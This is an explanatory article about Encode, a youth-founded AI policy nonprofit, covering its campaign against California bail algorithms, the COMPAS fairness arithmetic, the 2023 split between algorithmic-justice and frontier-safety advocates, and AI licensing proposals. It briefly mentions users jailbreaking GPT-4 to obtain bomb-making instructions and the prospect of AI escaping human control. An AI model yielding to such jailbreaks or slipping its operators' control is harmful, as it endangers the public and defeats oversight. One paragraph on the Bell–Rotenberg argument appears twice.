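# Encode: a youth-founded organization between algorithmic justice and frontier AI safety

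## What is Encode, and what divides the two camps it works with?

Encode is an American nonprofit that drafts, promotes and defends laws on artificial intelligence. Sneha Revanur founded it as Encode Justice in California in July 2020, when she was fifteen. In August 2026 Encode called itself a "small advocacy team" and listed ten people, seven in Washington, D.C., and the rest in San Francisco, Sacramento and Boston. It warned that AI can "enable bioweapons, hurt children, erode individual liberty, and even entirely escape human control."

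The successes Encode claims a share in are about as varied, including laws in California, New York and Illinois on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time), a federal law against sexual deepfakes, and a federal policy that leaves the decision to launch a nuclear weapon to a human. When Harvard's Berkman Klein Center invited Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, to speak in April 2026, it advertised a narrower set of topics: the state laws, the fight over how the ChatGPT maker OpenAI restructured itself, and the campaign against preemption, meaning federal action that would override state AI laws. Neither list includes racial bias in automated decisions, the group's original complaint.

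Encode Justice was a student network for its first four years. In June 2024, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, described it as a community of more than 1,000 high school and college students, with chapters in over 40 states and 30 countries (EFF, 2024). By 2026, a professional staff had replaced the student network.

Encode Justice shortened its name to Encode in the autumn of 2024, apparently without a formal announcement. The old name appears among the press contacts in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), which the organization issued on September 29 with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Economic Security California Action. Encode (2024) used the short name on October 24 in a release about a teenager's suicide, so the change falls between those dates. Late that year, a release on sexual deepfakes still ended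 with a paragraph headed "About Encode Justice."

### Two movements, two kinds of harm

Encode works with people from two movements that both want to restrain AI and have often distrusted each other. Algorithmic justice advocates oppose discrimination, surveillance and unaccountable automated decisions in places like courts, police departments, workplaces and schools. Frontier safety advocates want to prevent large-scale harm from the most capable models, including their misuse for weapons and a loss of human control over them. Encode Justice began as an algorithmic justice group and used that term. In a 2021 Christian Science Monitor article, *'An uprising': Youth activists bring digital rights to forefront*, Revanur complained that her generation had risen up over climate and guns but not over "technology and algorithmic justice."

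Judges use bail scores to help decide whether someone the police have arrested will wait for trial at home or in jail. A risk-assessment algorithm calculates the score from facts such as age, past arrests and missed court dates, to estimate how likely the defendant is to miss court or face another arrest. If people in two neighborhoods use illegal drugs at the same rate but police patrol one twice as heavily, residents of the heavily patrolled one will collect more arrests for the same conduct, so they will have longer records and higher scores. This can happen without anyone intending it, and the defendant may have no way to see the calculation or contest it.

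This harm falls on a particular person on a particular day, and a researcher can check it against court records. Algorithmic justice groups trust this kind of evidence most. *Written Statement of Janet Haven* (Haven, 2023) gave the Senate a typical list of harms: racially biased medical treatment, arbitrary decisions about benefits, civil rights abuses in policing, and damage to workers' jobs and economic prospects. Haven directs Data & Society, an independent institute that studies the social effects of automation. She asked Congress to require testing before deployment, assessments of a system's impact on the public, disclosure of data sources, and a human people can turn to when the system fails them. She also wanted agencies and companies to keep the option of not using AI where a system proves unsafe or violates people's rights. Most of these rules apply to how software is used, so they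 bind the court or hospital using it even when the software is very simple, as a bail score can be.

The frontier safety camp worries about a different kind of system, the general-purpose model. For example, a person with a grudge and little training in biology might try to grow a dangerous pathogen, asking a model for help each time a step fails. A weak model would help about as much as a search engine, but a strong enough one might supply the judgment of an experienced laboratory worker, and many more people would then be able to kill thousands. There are no court records of this harm, so the people who worry about it rely on experiments in which researchers ask a model for dangerous help before its release, and on projections from how fast models are improving. Revanur told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and runs a podcast, that this takes "a super high and initially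 uncomfortable degree of extrapolation."

The remedies apply to the developer and its model. A company might have to publish a safety plan, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers, or submit to a third-party audit of its safety practices. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) describes one such bill, Senate Bill 1047. It covered models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, a rough stand-in for capability, and aimed to prevent "critical harms" such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. A bail formula takes far too little computing power to reach any such threshold, and a rule about bail formulas would do nothing about the model in the pathogen example. So both movements can call for AI regulation but mean laws that barely overlap.

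Revanur has described the contrast in terms of how competent AI is. She told Zershaaneh Qureshi in a May 2026 interview that in 2020 she thought the main risk was that AI would not be good enough and that people would defer to it anyway. By the time of the interview, she worried more that society underestimates what AI can do. These fears are compatible, since a bad system in a courtroom and a very good one in a laboratory can exist in the same year, but they lead an advocate to watch different things.

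The movements also have different origins. Algorithmic justice came out of civil rights work, digital-rights groups and academic studies of bias. One of its best-known organizations, the Algorithmic Justice League, drew attention to racial and gender bias in facial recognition. The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini founded it in 2016 while she was a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab. Frontier safety developed in research institutes, AI laboratories and the foundations that funded work on the subject. Many of its early members held some form of longtermism, the view that the welfare of future generations should weigh heavily in what people do now. But people who aren't longtermists can also fear an engineered epidemic, because it would kill people alive today.

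### The quarrel of 2023

The two movements clashed publicly in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, published a letter calling on laboratories to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4. It eventually gathered some 33,000 signatures. In May the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

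The Center meant the sentence to make such worries easier to voice, and offered no argument with it. Supporters usually argued that regulators learn mostly from accidents. After a plane crash, for example, investigators find the fault and the next plane is safer. That method is useless against a disaster from which nobody recovers, and poor against one that kills millions the first time. If disasters of that size are possible, they reasoned, the rules have to come before the evidence that would ordinarily justify them, and a legislature that waits for documented injuries will act too late.

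Haven answered in December 2023, in a written statement for a Senate forum on "Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios." She argued that hypothetical threats are "by definition, unprovable and unfalsifiable." In response to the nuclear comparison, she wrote that politicians who moved against proliferation knew what the bombs do to people and cities, while there was "no equivalent real world evidence" for AI's existential threat. She argued that doomsday scenarios should not distract Congress from the documented injuries Americans were already suffering, and that laws against present harms would build the habits of testing and reporting needed to notice new dangers.

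Other critics questioned the motives of the executives who warned of extinction. They argued that these executives were selling the technology, and that warning that a product may become all-powerful also advertises it. Such a warning can also draw lawmakers' attention to machines that do not exist yet and away from those already on the market. Haven made a related point about alignment, the effort to make an AI system behave as its developer intends. She pointed out that a system can do exactly what its developer intends and still serve profit at the public's expense. The three chief executives' signatures gave the charge about motives some force, but it cannot explain the whole list, which also included the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, the security expert Bruce Schneier and many professors with no AI product to sell.

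The two texts contradict each other less than the tone of that year suggested. Haven granted that a doomsday was "to be sure, a risk," and objected to a policy that focused on it "exclusively, or even primarily." The Center asked for extinction to be *a* priority alongside others, though the others it named were pandemics and nuclear war, not biased medical software. Haven's complaint about unfalsifiable claims also fits some claims much better than others. Nobody can run a trial of human extinction, but an experiment can settle whether a model gives useful help with a poison. Haven herself cited researchers' tests of this as a case where good evaluation serves both causes.

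The scenarios Haven classed as "thought experiments" included a machine that finds and attacks weaknesses in critical infrastructure. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld a model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of its skill at hacking. Revanur told 80,000 Hours the next month that the announcement had spread a sense that "AI is actually a big deal." This does not refute Haven's view of where Congress should have begun in 2023, but it is no longer tenable to claim that such dangers have no empirical basis.

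Much of the fight was over attention and money. In late 2023, Okezue Bell, a student activist, and Marc Rotenberg, who founded the Center for AI and Digital Policy, wrote *The false choice holding up congressional action on AI* for The Hill. They complained that talk of catastrophe was drawing attention away from groups such as the Algorithmic Justice League, and that the millions Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, was spending on existential risk drew funds away from organizations working on AI ethics. They still thought lawmakers should refuse to choose between the camps, and they blamed the rift for inaction in Washington. I doubt the rift fully explains the inaction, because Congress has many reasons for passing few technology laws, and Bell and Rotenberg showed only that the two coincided.

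Much of the fight was over attention and money. Okezue Bell, a student activist, and Marc Rotenberg, who founded the Center for AI and Digital Policy, blamed the rift for inaction in Washington. Their claim is hard to accept in full, because Congress has many reasons for passing few technology laws, and they showed only that the rift and the inaction happened at the same time.

Encode Justice argued similarly on its website that "AI factionalism" had created a false choice and "serves no one." Some of the groups have since begun to sign the same documents. The American Federation of Teachers, Rotenberg's center and the Future of Life Institute, for example, all endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026).

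### How an outside group acts on laws and lawsuits

An outside group can shape a law by bringing a legislator draft text, recruiting allies to write and testify in support, and arguing over amendments until the final vote. California lets such a group formally back a bill as a co-sponsor. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that this gave Encode access to many of the negotiations over its two frontier AI bills, access she thinks outside groups rarely get in other states.

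In its *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024), Encode, a nonprofit, asked the judge in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI for permission to file an amicus brief, a legal argument from someone who is not a party to the case. If the judge accepts a brief, it joins the court record and the judge can consider its arguments, as Fortune (2025) explained of a later brief in the same case, but the judge does not have to follow them.

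Encode has used court briefs to support both of its causes. It presented its brief against OpenAI's restructuring as a defense of public safety in the development of advanced AI (Encode, 2024). Another brief, in a case about a chatbot and a teenage boy's suicide, urged the court not to dismiss his mother's suit before the two sides had exchanged evidence (Encode, *Youth Advocacy Organizations File Brief in Case of First Impression Supporting Mother*, 2025).

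### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | Revanur launches Encode Justice against Proposition 25, a California measure on bail algorithms that voters reject in November |
| July 2023 | Revanur joins Vice President Kamala Harris's roundtable on AI at the White House |
| September 29, 2024 | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047, the frontier AI bill that Encode Justice co-sponsored |
| Between September 29 and October 24, 2024 | Encode Justice becomes Encode |
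| December 29, 2024 | Encode announces its amicus brief against OpenAI's restructuring |
| April 1, 2025 | Youth-led groups file their amicus brief in the Character Technologies case |
| May 2025 | President Donald Trump signs the TAKE IT DOWN Act against sexual deepfakes |
| July 2025 | The Senate strips a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill |
| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53, California's frontier AI law |
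| December 2025 | Governor Kathy Hochul signs New York's RAISE Act |
| By August 2026 | Governor JB Pritzker signs Illinois SB 315, which requires third-party audits |

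## How did it begin as a campaign against bail algorithms?

In 2018 California passed a law to abolish cash bail, but voters rejected it two years later, before it took effect. Encode Justice began as a handful of teenagers campaigning for a "no" vote. They objected to the law's replacement for cash bail, which would have made algorithmic risk scores a compulsory part of deciding who waits for trial in jail. They did not want to keep cash bail either, which their allies also called unjust.

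### Cash bail and the law that would have ended it

Bail is a financial guarantee that a defendant will come back to court. Each California county's trial court keeps a list of bail amounts by crime. In Los Angeles County, bail was $20,000 for forgery and $250,000 for arson of a home, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 25* (2020). A person accused of forgery can deposit $20,000 with the court and generally gets it back after appearing. A person without that much money can pay a bail agent a fee, typically up to 10 percent, to guarantee the full sum. The agent keeps the fee, up to $2,000 in this case, even if the prosecutor drops the charge. A defendant who can't raise the fee generally stays in jail.

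In the California Secretary of State's official voter guide, *Prop 25*, supporters of the new law said about 46,000 Californians were in jail awaiting trial or sentencing because they could not afford bail. The state prints such arguments without checking them. Jail also affects how cases end. In the California counties that Human Rights Watch (2020) studied, 70 to 90 percent of people accused of misdemeanors and low-level felonies pleaded guilty to get out before their first possible trial date.

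Governor Jerry Brown signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 10* (2018), known as SB 10, that August. It would have taken money out of the decision and put this sequence in its place:

1. The jail releases most people arrested for misdemeanors within 12 hours, without scoring them.
2. Court or county staff assess nearly everyone else. They use a scoring tool from a state-approved list, along with the person's criminal history, and class the person as a low, medium or high risk of missing court or committing a new crime.
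3. Staff release eligible low-risk people, normally within 24 hours, on a written promise to return. Each county's court writes its own rule for medium-risk people. High-risk people stay in jail until arraignment, the first court hearing, and so do people charged with serious or violent felonies, whatever their score.
4. At arraignment the judge releases the defendant unless the prosecutor asks for "preventive detention," meaning jail until trial with no sum that would buy release. To order it, the judge must hold a hearing and find clear and convincing evidence that no condition, such as electronic monitoring, would reasonably protect the public or bring the defendant back.

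The score would have mattered most in the first day or two, when it could settle a person's release without a judge. After that it would have been advice, but judges would have had to give "significant weight" to the staff's assessment until the detention hearing. At the hearing, a high score combined with certain other facts, such as a recent conviction for a violent felony, would have created a presumption in favor of jail that the defendant had to overcome. So opponents exaggerated when they wrote in the voter guide of "computer-based profiling to determine who goes free," and supporters understated the score's role when they replied that judges, not algorithms, would make the decisions.

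The law would also have closed down an industry that collected about $560 million in fees in 2018. Local News Matters (2020) reported that a political consultant in Sacramento told the head of the American Bail Coalition, a trade group, that bail companies were now in the same position as plastics companies. Plastics companies had paid to put California's ban on single-use bags before the voters, and bail companies did the same with SB 10. A referendum in California suspends a new law as soon as it qualifies for the ballot, and this one qualified in January 2019, nine months before SB 10 was due to take effect.

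Proposition 25 therefore asked voters whether to keep a law that had not yet taken effect. A yes vote was for replacing cash bail with the assessments and a no vote was for keeping cash bail, so voters who disliked both systems had no way to reject both.

### How a record becomes a score

A pretrial tool scores defendants by adding up points. Its designers find traits that went with missed court dates or new arrests among past defendants, and assign points to those traits. The Legislative Analyst's Office described one tool that gives extra points to people under 22. Repeated failures to appear in court also add points. A 20-year-old who has missed two hearings will therefore score higher than a 40-year-old with a clean record, even if police arrested them for the same thing. Somebody also has to decide how many points make a person "high risk." Human Rights Watch objected that whoever controls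 this threshold can lower it and jail more people, though nothing about the defendants has changed.

California's counties used different tools, and SB 10 would have let them keep choosing their own. San Francisco and Sonoma used the Public Safety Assessment, which Nigel Duara described in Local News Matters (2020) as a nine-factor test, with factors such as age, past convictions and failures to appear. Los Angeles County used a modified version of COMPAS, a longer commercial tool, according to Vice (2020). COMPAS draws on 137 questions, including whether a defendant's friends or relatives have been arrested and whether the defendant thinks a hungry person has a right to steal. Its developer, Northpointe, kept the formula secret.

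### The study that prompted Revanur

Revanur told Mic, in *These young activists are battling all-knowing tech*, that she had found an investigation showing "staggering rates of racial bias in very similar algorithms." The investigation was a 2016 study of COMPAS by ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, which explained its method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, scored in 2013 and 2014. It kept the 11,757 who were scored before trial, matched them to court records by name and date of birth, and looked for a new arrest within two years. It calculated error rates using 7,214 people with a full two years of follow-up. The scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica treated scores of 5 or higher, which Northpointe labels medium or high, as predictions of rearrest.

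| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those not rearrested, share scored medium or high | 45% | 23% |
| Of those rearrested, share scored low | 28% | 48% |
| Of those scored medium or high, share rearrested | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasized the top two rows. Mic later reported that the tool had labeled Black people as likely future criminals at nearly twice the rate of white people, but that gap applies only to people who did not reoffend. Among all defendants in ProPublica's tables, 59 percent of Black defendants and 35 percent of white defendants scored medium or high risk.

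Northpointe disputed the analysis and pointed to the bottom row. It argued that a high score meant about the same thing whatever the defendant's race, and that this is what a judge reading a score needs to know. Other critics found a mistake in the data. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) explains that ProPublica had assembled its sample in a way that raised the two-year rearrest rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The mistake had little effect on the rates in the top two rows, so the racial gap remains after the correction.

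The study's implications for California are less clear. It was relevant, since Broward County used COMPAS mainly for pretrial release and Los Angeles had a version of the same product. But the Public Safety Assessment relies on far fewer facts, none of them about a defendant's friends or opinions. Pretrial tools also estimate whether someone will miss court, and ProPublica did not test the COMPAS score for that. The closest local evidence was a study by the California Policy Lab at UC Berkeley, reported by Duara. It found that using an algorithm in San Francisco and Sonoma would have meant more releases and less time in jail for people arrested in 2017 and 2018.

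### Why nobody can engineer the bias away

ProPublica and Northpointe were both right about their numbers. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why, using an equation that ties the rates together:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group that goes on to reoffend. FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share the tool labels high risk among people who do not reoffend. FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share it labels low risk among people who reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share who reoffend among people labeled high risk.

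If the tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, it treats the groups alike by Northpointe's standard.

In the first group p is 0.5, so 500 people reoffend, and the tool correctly labels 300 of them high risk. Those 300 have to be 60 percent of everyone it labels high risk, so it gives that label to 500 people and is wrong about 200. Since 500 people in this group do not reoffend, the false-positive rate is 200 out of 500, or 40 percent.

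In the second group p is 0.3, so 300 people reoffend. The tool labels 300 people as high risk, of whom 180 reoffend and 120 do not. But this group has 700 people who do not reoffend, so the tool wrongly labels about 17 percent of them.

So a person who would not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be labeled high-risk in the first group as in the second, even though nobody put race into the formula or made a programming error. An engineer could lower the first group's false-positive rate to 17 percent, but to keep PPV at 0.6, the tool would then have to miss about 74 percent of that group's reoffenders, compared with 40 percent in the other group. The unfairness would shift from false positives to false negatives. In the Broward data, the base rates were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants, so Northpointe could not have met both its own standard of fairness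 and ProPublica's.

The conflict disappears only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a closely related result at about the same time. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) adds that approximate fairness is still possible, but that it reduces predictive power, and by more as the base rates move apart. Engineers can therefore shrink whichever gap someone tells them to, but they cannot satisfy every reasonable definition of fairness at once, and choosing between the definitions is a political decision.

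This arithmetic helped the no campaign less than it might seem, because it applies to any method of sorting people into high and low risk, including a judge's hunches. It is therefore not a reason to prefer cash bail to an algorithm.

The value of p is also distorted, because courts record arrests, not crimes, and heavier policing inflates the count. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, compared Black defendants in ProPublica's data with otherwise similar people and estimated that race alone raised their scores by 12 to 19 percent. They also found that common statistical models trained on the data made the bias worse. They argue that a fairness rule can make a tool worse at predicting arrests without making it worse at predicting crime. This weakens the claim that fairness must endanger the public. But they acknowledge that reliable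 data on who commits crimes do not exist, so the engineer still has no better target.

Rare crimes are also hard to predict. Perhaps 2 to 5 percent of people released before trial are rearrested for a violent felony. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) applies the measured performance of COMPAS to such rates. At 2 percent, only about 8 percent of the people the tool flags would be rearrested for a violent felony, so a court would have to jail 12 or 13 of them to prevent one offense.

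Some experts had similar concerns well before Revanur did. Duara reported that after SB 10 became law, 27 academics from institutions including MIT and Harvard withdrew their support for pretrial tools because the tools treated the chance of any arrest as the risk of violence. The Pretrial Justice Institute, long the leading advocate of the algorithmic approach, wrote "We made a mistake" when it also dropped its support in February 2020.

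### The students and their allies

Revanur launched Encode Justice that July. She told Mic that she and 15 other teenagers published op-eds, organized phone banks and held events. Mrudula Rapaka, a high school student in Virginia, told The Christian Science Monitor that she saw Revanur's Instagram posts and began calling California voters to ask them to vote no. It is unknown how many voters the group reached.

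A joint statement against Proposition 25 by JusticeLA, a coalition opposed to mass incarceration, is better evidence of the group's part. Human Rights Watch published it three weeks before the election. Encode Justice signed it along with about two dozen others, including Color of Change, the Los Angeles County public defenders' union and the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition. Revanur later told The Williams Record, her college newspaper, that she and her friends decided to become an organization after the victory, but the statement already listed Encode Justice as a signer in October.

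She told the same paper that the campaign had lacked a substantial youth voice. That is debatable, since the Youth Justice Coalition and Communities United for Restorative Youth Justice also signed the statement. She also named the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Southern California as a partner.

The signatories also opposed SB 10 for reasons other than its algorithms. They complained that its sponsor had replaced the text days before the vote, that it would pay probation departments to supervise people, and that judges could now jail people outright in cases where they previously had to set bail. John Raphling of Human Rights Watch thought judges would use the new power freely, and told Vice that they often override a tool's recommendation to release someone but rarely its recommendation to detain. The requirement for clear and convincing evidence did limit that power, but it applied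 to a prediction about what a defendant might do later, which the defendant could hardly disprove.

Other reformers wanted a yes vote. The vice-chair of the Legislative Black Caucus and an advocate from the Western Center on Law and Poverty signed the supporters' rebuttal in the voter guide. Sam Lewis, who once served a life sentence and now directs the Anti-Recidivism Coalition, told Courthouse News that improving a law can take years of work. He pointed to a 2019 act, SB 36, that already required that the tools be reviewed for bias every three years.

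The two sides disagreed mainly about whether the law would later be improved. Lewis expected the legislature to fix its flaws, while Human Rights Watch expected the flawed law to block anything better. The yes side had stronger evidence about the immediate effect. Courthouse News cited an estimate by the Public Policy Institute of California that SB 10 would release nearly 276,000 people a year within 12 hours of arrest, including 142,500 whom jails were then holding for about two days. The Legislative Analyst's Office also expected fewer people in jail overall, though it warned that courts might detain some defendants who would otherwise have paid for their release.

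Campaigning for a no vote also meant siding with the bail industry. The California NAACP openly campaigned beside it, and the NAACP chapter's president and the head of a crime victims' group signed the main argument against the measure. Human Rights Watch urged a no vote while condemning what the industry wanted. California's three ACLU affiliates had all opposed SB 10, but the director of the Northern California affiliate refused to join bail companies in overturning it, saying the companies wanted only "to protect their bottom line," according to Ballotpedia's *California Elimination of Cash Bail Referendum (2020)*.

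### Who defeated Proposition 25?

On election day, 56 percent of voters rejected the measure, as the Electronic Privacy Information Center reported in *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020). Encode Justice has treated this as its first victory. It was on the winning side, but that does not show that it affected the result.

The bail industry has a much better claim to credit for Proposition 25's defeat. Without its referendum there would have been no vote, and Local News Matters put its spending at $11 million. But money alone does not explain the outcome. By mid-October the yes campaign had raised $13.4 million against the opposition's $10.2 million, according to the California Secretary of State (2020). One of the yes side's main donors was John Arnold, whose philanthropy developed the Public Safety Assessment, and CalMatters' *Proposition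 25* lists Governor Newsom and the state Democratic Party among the supporters. The measure still lost by about 13 points, so something in the case against it must have persuaded people.

The case against algorithms may have persuaded some voters, but they could have heard it without the students. The industry-backed campaign warned on its website that algorithms might suit song recommendations but were "biased and flawed when it comes to justice," and the NAACP made almost the same point in the official voter guide. Other voters may have said no because sheriffs told them the law would free dangerous people. For Encode Justice to have decided the result, more than a tenth of no voters would have had to vote that way because of a few teenagers' campaigning. Nobody has shown that this happened, and it is very unlikely.

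The no vote kept cash bail and stopped the state from making pretrial algorithms compulsory everywhere, but it did not remove them from California's courts. EFF pointed out afterward that 49 of the state's 58 counties were already using pretrial tools in their bail systems.

### From bail to surveillance, 2021–2022

After the vote, the group had a team but no campaign. Revanur told Mic that the problem now seemed to extend well beyond California and criminal justice, to health care, voting and employment. The group's next large target was facial recognition. Damilola Awofisayo, who became its director of external affairs, had missed the first week of a summer camp after software matched her name to someone else's picture. Encode Justice's Stand Up to Surveillance campaign sought a federal ban on government use of facial recognition.

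The students' argument had changed by the time they opposed facial recognition. They had attacked bail tools mostly for being biased, which invites the reply that someone should build a better one. But they didn't want facial recognition improved, because a system that recognized everyone perfectly would let the government follow everyone. Revanur said such algorithms are "dangerous when they're accurate, and they're dangerous when they're not." Her complaint about bail scores was that they were inaccurate, and the danger of accurate algorithms is closer to the fear of capable systems that she took up later.

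In 2021, the Christian Science Monitor reported that members were also following surveillance rules in Baltimore and a privacy bill in Washington State, and had begun to oppose software that watches students during tests or tries to identify those likely to become violent. They gave talks to school classes over Zoom. In a talk to a computer science class in Mississippi, education director Vidya Bharadwaj showed how a model that estimates house prices could undervalue Black families' homes.

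Much of what is known about the scale of this work comes from the group itself. Bharadwaj estimated that the classroom talks had reached more than 3,000 students in four months, and the count of more than 20 meetings with elected officials also seems to come from the group. In Massachusetts, someone outside the group had seen its work. Kade Crockford of the state's ACLU, an ally who was organizing school protests with Encode Justice in support of a state ban on facial recognition, called its tracking of legislation "very sophisticated."

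By 2022 Encode Justice had also attached its name to a federal project, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022). The *Blueprint* set out five principles, including protection from algorithmic discrimination, an explanation when an automated system affects someone, and the option of turning to a human instead. All of these would have helped a defendant with an unexplained COMPAS score. The office drew on panel discussions, public listening sessions, private meetings and written comments to prepare the document.

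In May 2022, Encode Justice was one of fifteen organizations that endorsed a statement by Marc Rotenberg's Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) urging the White House to finish the Blueprint, according to CAIDP's *Support the OSTP AI Bill of Rights* (2022). Revanur signed a second letter that October, but the White House released the Blueprint while the center was still collecting signatures. The May endorsement may have added a little pressure, but it doesn't show that the students influenced the text. The Blueprint was non-binding, so a defendant held in jail because of a high risk score could not have enforced it in court.

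## Why did it take up catastrophic risk, and how did it combine the two agendas?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the month after the White House published the Blueprint and during Revanur's first semester at Williams College. Within a year, Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute had warned Congress in a letter that people might lose control of AI, "with potentially existential consequences." In the same letter, Encode Justice promised to keep working on the harms it already opposed.

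### How Revanur changed her mind

Revanur told Qureshi in 2026 that she had changed her mind through using ChatGPT every day, not because of any particular argument. Friends who knew about her advocacy had earlier tried to reason with her about more powerful AI, but they hadn't persuaded her because she was "fundamentally a capabilities sceptic." ChatGPT exceeded her expectations by so much that she stopped trusting her sense of what AI would never be able to do.

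Someone who has badly underestimated a technology has good reason to take a wider range of futures seriously, but the mistake is little evidence of which one will happen. A chatbot's ability to draft a good email is not evidence that a later system will resist its operators. Revanur needed arguments like the ones she had dismissed to support that conclusion. By 2024 she was recommending *Human Compatible*, in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that machines pursuing badly chosen goals could escape human control.

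Her worry about authority did not change. She told Qureshi that in 2020 she had expected society to "gradually hand over the keys" to AI, starting with places like the courts. In 2026 she asked whom people could trust with the keys if a president controlled superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. She also feared that the executive branch would grasp the power of AI long before Congress and the courts did.

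Her view of AI itself reversed. In 2020 she organized phone banks to stop California from making an algorithm compulsory in its courts. One remedy she now favors is getting judges and legislators to adopt AI faster, so that they keep up with the executive branch. The two positions are compatible, since a judge can use AI for research without letting it score defendants, but she used to worry that courts relied on AI too much and now worries that they have too little of it.

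Revanur's account somewhat simplifies what she said at the time. In 2021, before ChatGPT, she was already calling facial recognition dangerous even when accurate, so she was not only concerned about systems that worked badly. The change after ChatGPT also looks gradual. In 2023, The Williams Record listed social media and job losses as the group's newer subjects and did not mention catastrophe, though Revanur spoke of a "growing tension" between present and longer-term risks. That September, a profile in TIME described how ChatGPT had taken over her friends' writing, from emails to breakup texts, but only to explain why young people should have a say in regulating it.

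She also gave different reasons then. In Drollette's *Interview with Sneha Revanur, “the Greta Thunberg of AI”*, published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in January 2024, she said that new catastrophic risks had become apparent over the past year. She cited users who had "jailbroken" GPT-4, getting around its safeguards, and obtained bomb-making instructions. She also cited research showing that drug-discovery software could design tens of thousands of lethal chemical weapons within hours.

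Neither finding supports much of what she concluded from it. The jailbreak showed that safeguards were weak, but people could find bomb instructions before GPT-4, and a homemade bomb rarely kills on the scale of an epidemic. The chemical weapons were computer designs that somebody would still have had to make, and they came from specialized software, not a general-purpose model. Revanur went on to warn Drollette of "systems slipping out of our control," but in both cases the software did what a person asked.

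The researchers had published the chemical-weapons result in March 2022, months before ChatGPT. If Revanur knew of it then, it did not change her mind. This makes her later account more believable on the main point. She probably cited the findings in 2024 because they were more likely to persuade a stranger than her own surprise at a chatbot.

Revanur also had a practical incentive. In a 2024 Mozilla interview, *Sneha Revanur on empowering youth voices in AI*, she recalled wondering two years earlier whether she was "just screaming into the void." After ChatGPT, lawmakers who had once ignored Encode Justice were asking it for briefings. An advocacy group has an obvious reason to take up issues that legislators have started to worry about. The Future of Life Institute has also given Encode money. None of this shows that she was insincere. She could have been motivated by both conviction and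 opportunity, and her interviews cannot show how much each mattered.

Encode's priorities changed more slowly than her beliefs. She told Mozilla that Encode's top priority for 2024 was deepfakes and disinformation. She listed catastrophic risk last among other concerns, after autonomous weapons, algorithmic bias and job loss.

### Looking for a common cause

In *Meet the college student trying to protect you from an "A.I. Chernobyl"*, a 2024 interview with The Ink, Revanur said that many of AI's problems come from its "amplifying the worst of human nature" and human institutions. This shared cause links the two agendas: a bail score can amplify unequal policing, disinformation tools help liars spread falsehoods, and a model that helps with a pathogen makes a would-be killer more dangerous.

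It does not explain loss of control, where the danger would come from the system's own behavior even if everyone using it meant well. Revanur acknowledged to The Ink that some threats were new, but her examples were all weapons that a person would have to use. Her older worry about delegation applies more broadly. A court that defers to a score it cannot inspect and a company that lets an AI system run its operations unsupervised have both given up a decision they may struggle to take back. The analogy helps explain why one person might care about both problems, but it doesn't show that one law could deal with both, as Encode Justice went on to propose.

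### One license for both kinds of harm

On October 17, 2023, Human Rights Watch (2023) joined 86 other human rights and civil rights groups in urging Congress to focus on AI's current impacts. Eight days later, Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute sent *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023), a letter to eight members of Congress, including Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer. The letter called the choice between documented harms and possible catastrophes false, and proposed a federal license to address both. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, had already proposed something similar.

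The license would have covered general-purpose AI and "high-risk use cases of narrow AI," a phrase broad enough to include a bail score. Independent evaluators would have checked for bias, discrimination and manipulation of users, as well as loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. Scrutiny would have been tiered, with the strictest for the most capable models. Before releasing an advanced system, a developer would have had to show that it was "ethical, fair, safe, and reliable" and that its likely benefits outweighed its risks.

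The license would have moved the burden of proof to the developer, which would have had to make its case before release. This suited both camps, because each had reason not to rely on proving harm afterward. A defendant who suspects that a secret formula is biased usually has to prove it after the damage is done, without seeing the formula. For someone who fears an engineered epidemic, suing the developer afterward would be too late.

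The letter did not say how a developer could make that case. The COMPAS dispute had shown that definitions of fairness can be mathematically incompatible, so the licensing office would have had to pick one. General-purpose models are also hard to evaluate for bias, because one company may use a model to rank job applicants and another to translate menus. Evaluators cannot test every use before release, and much of the bias appears only in use.

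"Safe" was no easier, since evaluators can only test for the failures they think of. Depending on how strictly it read the standard, an office might never have licensed an advanced model or might have approved any model with enough paperwork.

The two groups wanted a new federal body to run the system and compared it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The comparison is odd because American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the agency investigates defects and orders recalls after the cars are on the road. The Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a new drug before anyone can sell it, is much closer to what the letter described.

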